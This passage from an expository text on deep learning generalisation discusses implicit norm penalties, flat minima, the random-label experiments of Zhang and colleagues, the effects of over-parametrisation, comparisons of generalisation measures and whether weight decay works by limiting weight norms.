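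If half the sum of the squared errors is 0.00005, for example, each known entry is off by at most 0.01, so the size of x is at least 98. Razin and Cohen observed the same growth in experiments with finite steps, and it was stronger at depth 3 and above than at depth 2. If the known zero is replaced by a small number ε, x is guaranteed to grow only to a value of order 1/ε. Because x has no correct value, the problem shows which solutions training tends to produce, but not whether that tendency helps prediction.

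Ongie and Parhi present their result that weight decay leads to a quasi-norm at depths above 2 as a justification for the idea that norms cannot explain deep learning. Their quasi-norm does not explain this example, however, because Razin and Cohen's theorem covers quasi-norms too. The two singular values of the completed matrix are s and 1/s, so the representation cost at depth L is

s^(2/L) + s^(−2/L).

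At every depth, this penalty has its minimum of 2 at s = 1, where x = 0. For x = 100, the penalty is about 100 at depth 2 but only 2.9 at depth 10. Weight decay would therefore keep x finite, but it pulls x towards zero much more weakly in a deep network.

### Large steps and rarely active units

Some researchers have looked for an implicit penalty in the step size. Suppose the loss near a minimum is κu²/2 in some direction, where u is the displacement from the minimum. A gradient step of size η changes u to (1 − ηκ)u, which is farther from the minimum if the curvature κ is larger than 2/η. Training with large steps can therefore settle only at flat minima. Earlier work found that networks with a single input variable predict nearly as well as any method can at such minima, at least away from the ends of the data.

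Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that this does not carry over to networks with many inputs. For one hidden layer, flatness limits a weighted path norm, in which a unit counts for little if it is active on few training examples. With inputs spread evenly over the unit ball in d dimensions, a unit whose crease lies at distance t from the centre has a weighting of about (1 − t)^(d + 2). For d = 10, a unit with its crease halfway to the boundary is active on about 4% of the ball, and its weight counts for about 1/4,096 as much as that of a unit with its crease through the centre. A network at a flat minimum can therefore have very large weights on rarely active units, which can fit individual noisy examples.

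In the worst case, the gap between training and test loss at flat minima shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d + 1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs to the network. Halving the gap therefore takes at least about 45 times as many examples when d is 10, and 47 million times as many when d is 50. For networks that minimise the loss with weight decay, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so about 16 times as many examples are enough to halve the gap for any number of inputs.

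Liang and colleagues also trained networks on noisy values of a linear function with one to five inputs. With five inputs and no weight decay, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so ten times as much data reduced it by only about 20%. With weight decay, it fell faster than n^(−0.5). In another experiment, with 10 inputs, 512 examples and 2,048 units, training with large steps left the units active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean-square error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise, compared with 0.055 for training with weight decay. The runs with weight decay also used much smaller steps, so the experiments alone do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of step size. The theorem supports the same explanation, but only for inputs spread evenly over a ball, and real data may have more structure.

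### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known test of the link between size and prediction in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard networks fitted these labels almost perfectly with the same training settings used for the true labels, but their accuracy on test images was about 10%, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same networks predicted far better than chance, even without weight decay. The table gives accuracies in per cent for training without randomly cropped images.

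| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels, no weight decay | Test accuracy, true labels, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100.0 | 85.75 | 86.03 |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 100.0 | 82.00 | 83.00 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82 | 76.07 | 77.36 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100.0 | 52.39 | 53.35 |
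| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 99.34 | 50.51 | 50.39 |

A guarantee based only on size is therefore useless for these networks, although they do learn from the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits this puzzle a decade later. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, they should have failed to fit random labels.

The norm theory can account for this because it does not require the whole class to be simple. Random labels may require a large norm and true labels only a small one, in which case a bound based on the norm would distinguish between them. Some of the results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. With weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, weight decay reduced the training accuracy on random labels from 95% to 88%. But the Inception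 network and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, so the penalty was too weak to prevent memorisation.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit penalties are neither necessary nor sufficient for good prediction. On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed the test accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point. It mattered more on ImageNet, where adding it alone raised the accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%. Randomly altering the training images instead raised it to 73.0%.

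They also gave an example in which a larger norm came with a lower test error. A kernel method that fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform was applied to the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. This is weak evidence against the norm theory, because the transform changes both the inputs and the space of functions in which the norm is measured. A bound for kernel methods also depends on the size of the transformed inputs, so the two norms are not directly comparable.

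### What happens to the weights as networks grow wider?

*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments on networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 units, trained without weight decay on three sets of images. On CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, 128 units were enough to fit all the training examples, but the test error continued to fall in much wider networks.

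The total norm of the hidden layer eventually rose with width, which by itself would predict worse results. Most of the increase came from the random starting weights. As width grew, the hidden weights moved a shorter total distance during training, and the norm of the output layer fell slightly. For each hidden unit, both the distance moved and the length of the output weights shrank faster than 1/√h, where h is the number of units. The squares of h values of size 1/√h sum to 1, so the total shrinks if each value falls faster than that.

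Neyshabur and colleagues turned these observations into a bound based mainly on the product of the two shrinking totals. It was the only one of the six bounds they compared that decreased as the networks grew. It also distinguished networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. But its values were far larger than the number of training examples, so it guaranteed nothing about the test error.

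The hidden weights may also move little because a very wide layer of random units already contains useful ones, so training has to do little more than select among them. In the extreme case, the network behaves like a kernel method with fixed units, and a kernel norm describes it better than the representation cost does.

### Which measures predict the gap?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on a much larger set of networks. They used three values for each of seven training settings, including depth, width, step size and weight decay, and trained the resulting 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 until the loss was about 0.01. For each measure, they calculated how well its ranking of the networks agreed with the ranking by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error.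 A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly the reverse order. The second column of scores averages comparisons in which only one setting changes.

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
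| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

Counting weights gave the wrong direction, since larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. The path norm was the best of the norms in the table and the only one with a positive score for all seven settings. Its score of 0.373 means that it ranked about 69% of pairs correctly. Much of its success came from depth, for which it scored 0.934. Its average score over the other six settings was only 0.21.

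In the larger study, the distance from the starting weights did not track the gap even when only the width changed, although it had done so in the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues. Their networks had a single hidden layer and were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In the larger study, more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the distance.

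The best measure was sharpness, which is how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%, with the change to each weight scaled to that weight's size. Liang and colleagues found that networks at flat minima can predict badly, but their theorem concerns the worst case for one hidden layer and evenly spread inputs, so flatness could still be a useful guide for image classifiers.

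Averages like these can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures with 1.6 million ranking comparisons on CIFAR-10 and the house-number images. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one training environment. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

Nagarajan and Kolter reported in 2019 that the norms of trained networks can also grow with the number of training examples, and that some norm-based bounds therefore get worse as examples are added. A bound of order R/√m on m examples shrinks only if the norm R grows more slowly than √m. If quadrupling the number of examples doubles the norm, the bound stays the same, even if the test error falls.

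More generally, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) argues that no measure can be tight in every setting. Suppose there is a huge set of inputs, and the networks are large enough to produce every labelling of them. In one case, the correct labelling f is random and the learner happens to return f whatever examples it receives. In another, the correct labelling is a different random one, and the learner returns a random labelling that agrees with it on the training examples. Someone who sees only the examples and the returned function cannot tell the two cases apart. The error on new inputs is 0 in the first case and about 1/2 in the second, so any estimate based on this information must be off by at least about 1/4 on average in one of the cases. A tight measure therefore has to use further knowledge about the task or the training method.

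### Does weight decay work by limiting the norm?

Weight decay can improve predictions without restricting which functions a network can compute. The Inception network above uses batch normalisation, which rescales the input to each unit's activation to a standard mean and spread. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c then leaves the function unchanged but divides their gradient by c, so a training step becomes c² times smaller relative to the length of the weights. If weight decay halves these weights, each step changes their direction about four times as much, so in such layers weight decay in effect controls the step size. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also normalise signals between layers, so the size of their weights is an unreliable guide to the complexity of the function.

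The data of Jiang and colleagues suggest something similar. When they changed only the weight decay, a stronger penalty usually gave a smaller gap, with a score of 0.735. If the penalty worked by reducing the norm, the norm should have predicted these differences well, but the norm of all the weights scored only 0.124 and the path norm 0.338, while sharpness scored 0.741. These scores are consistent with weight decay working by changing the kind of minimum that training finds, although a correlation cannot establish the cause.
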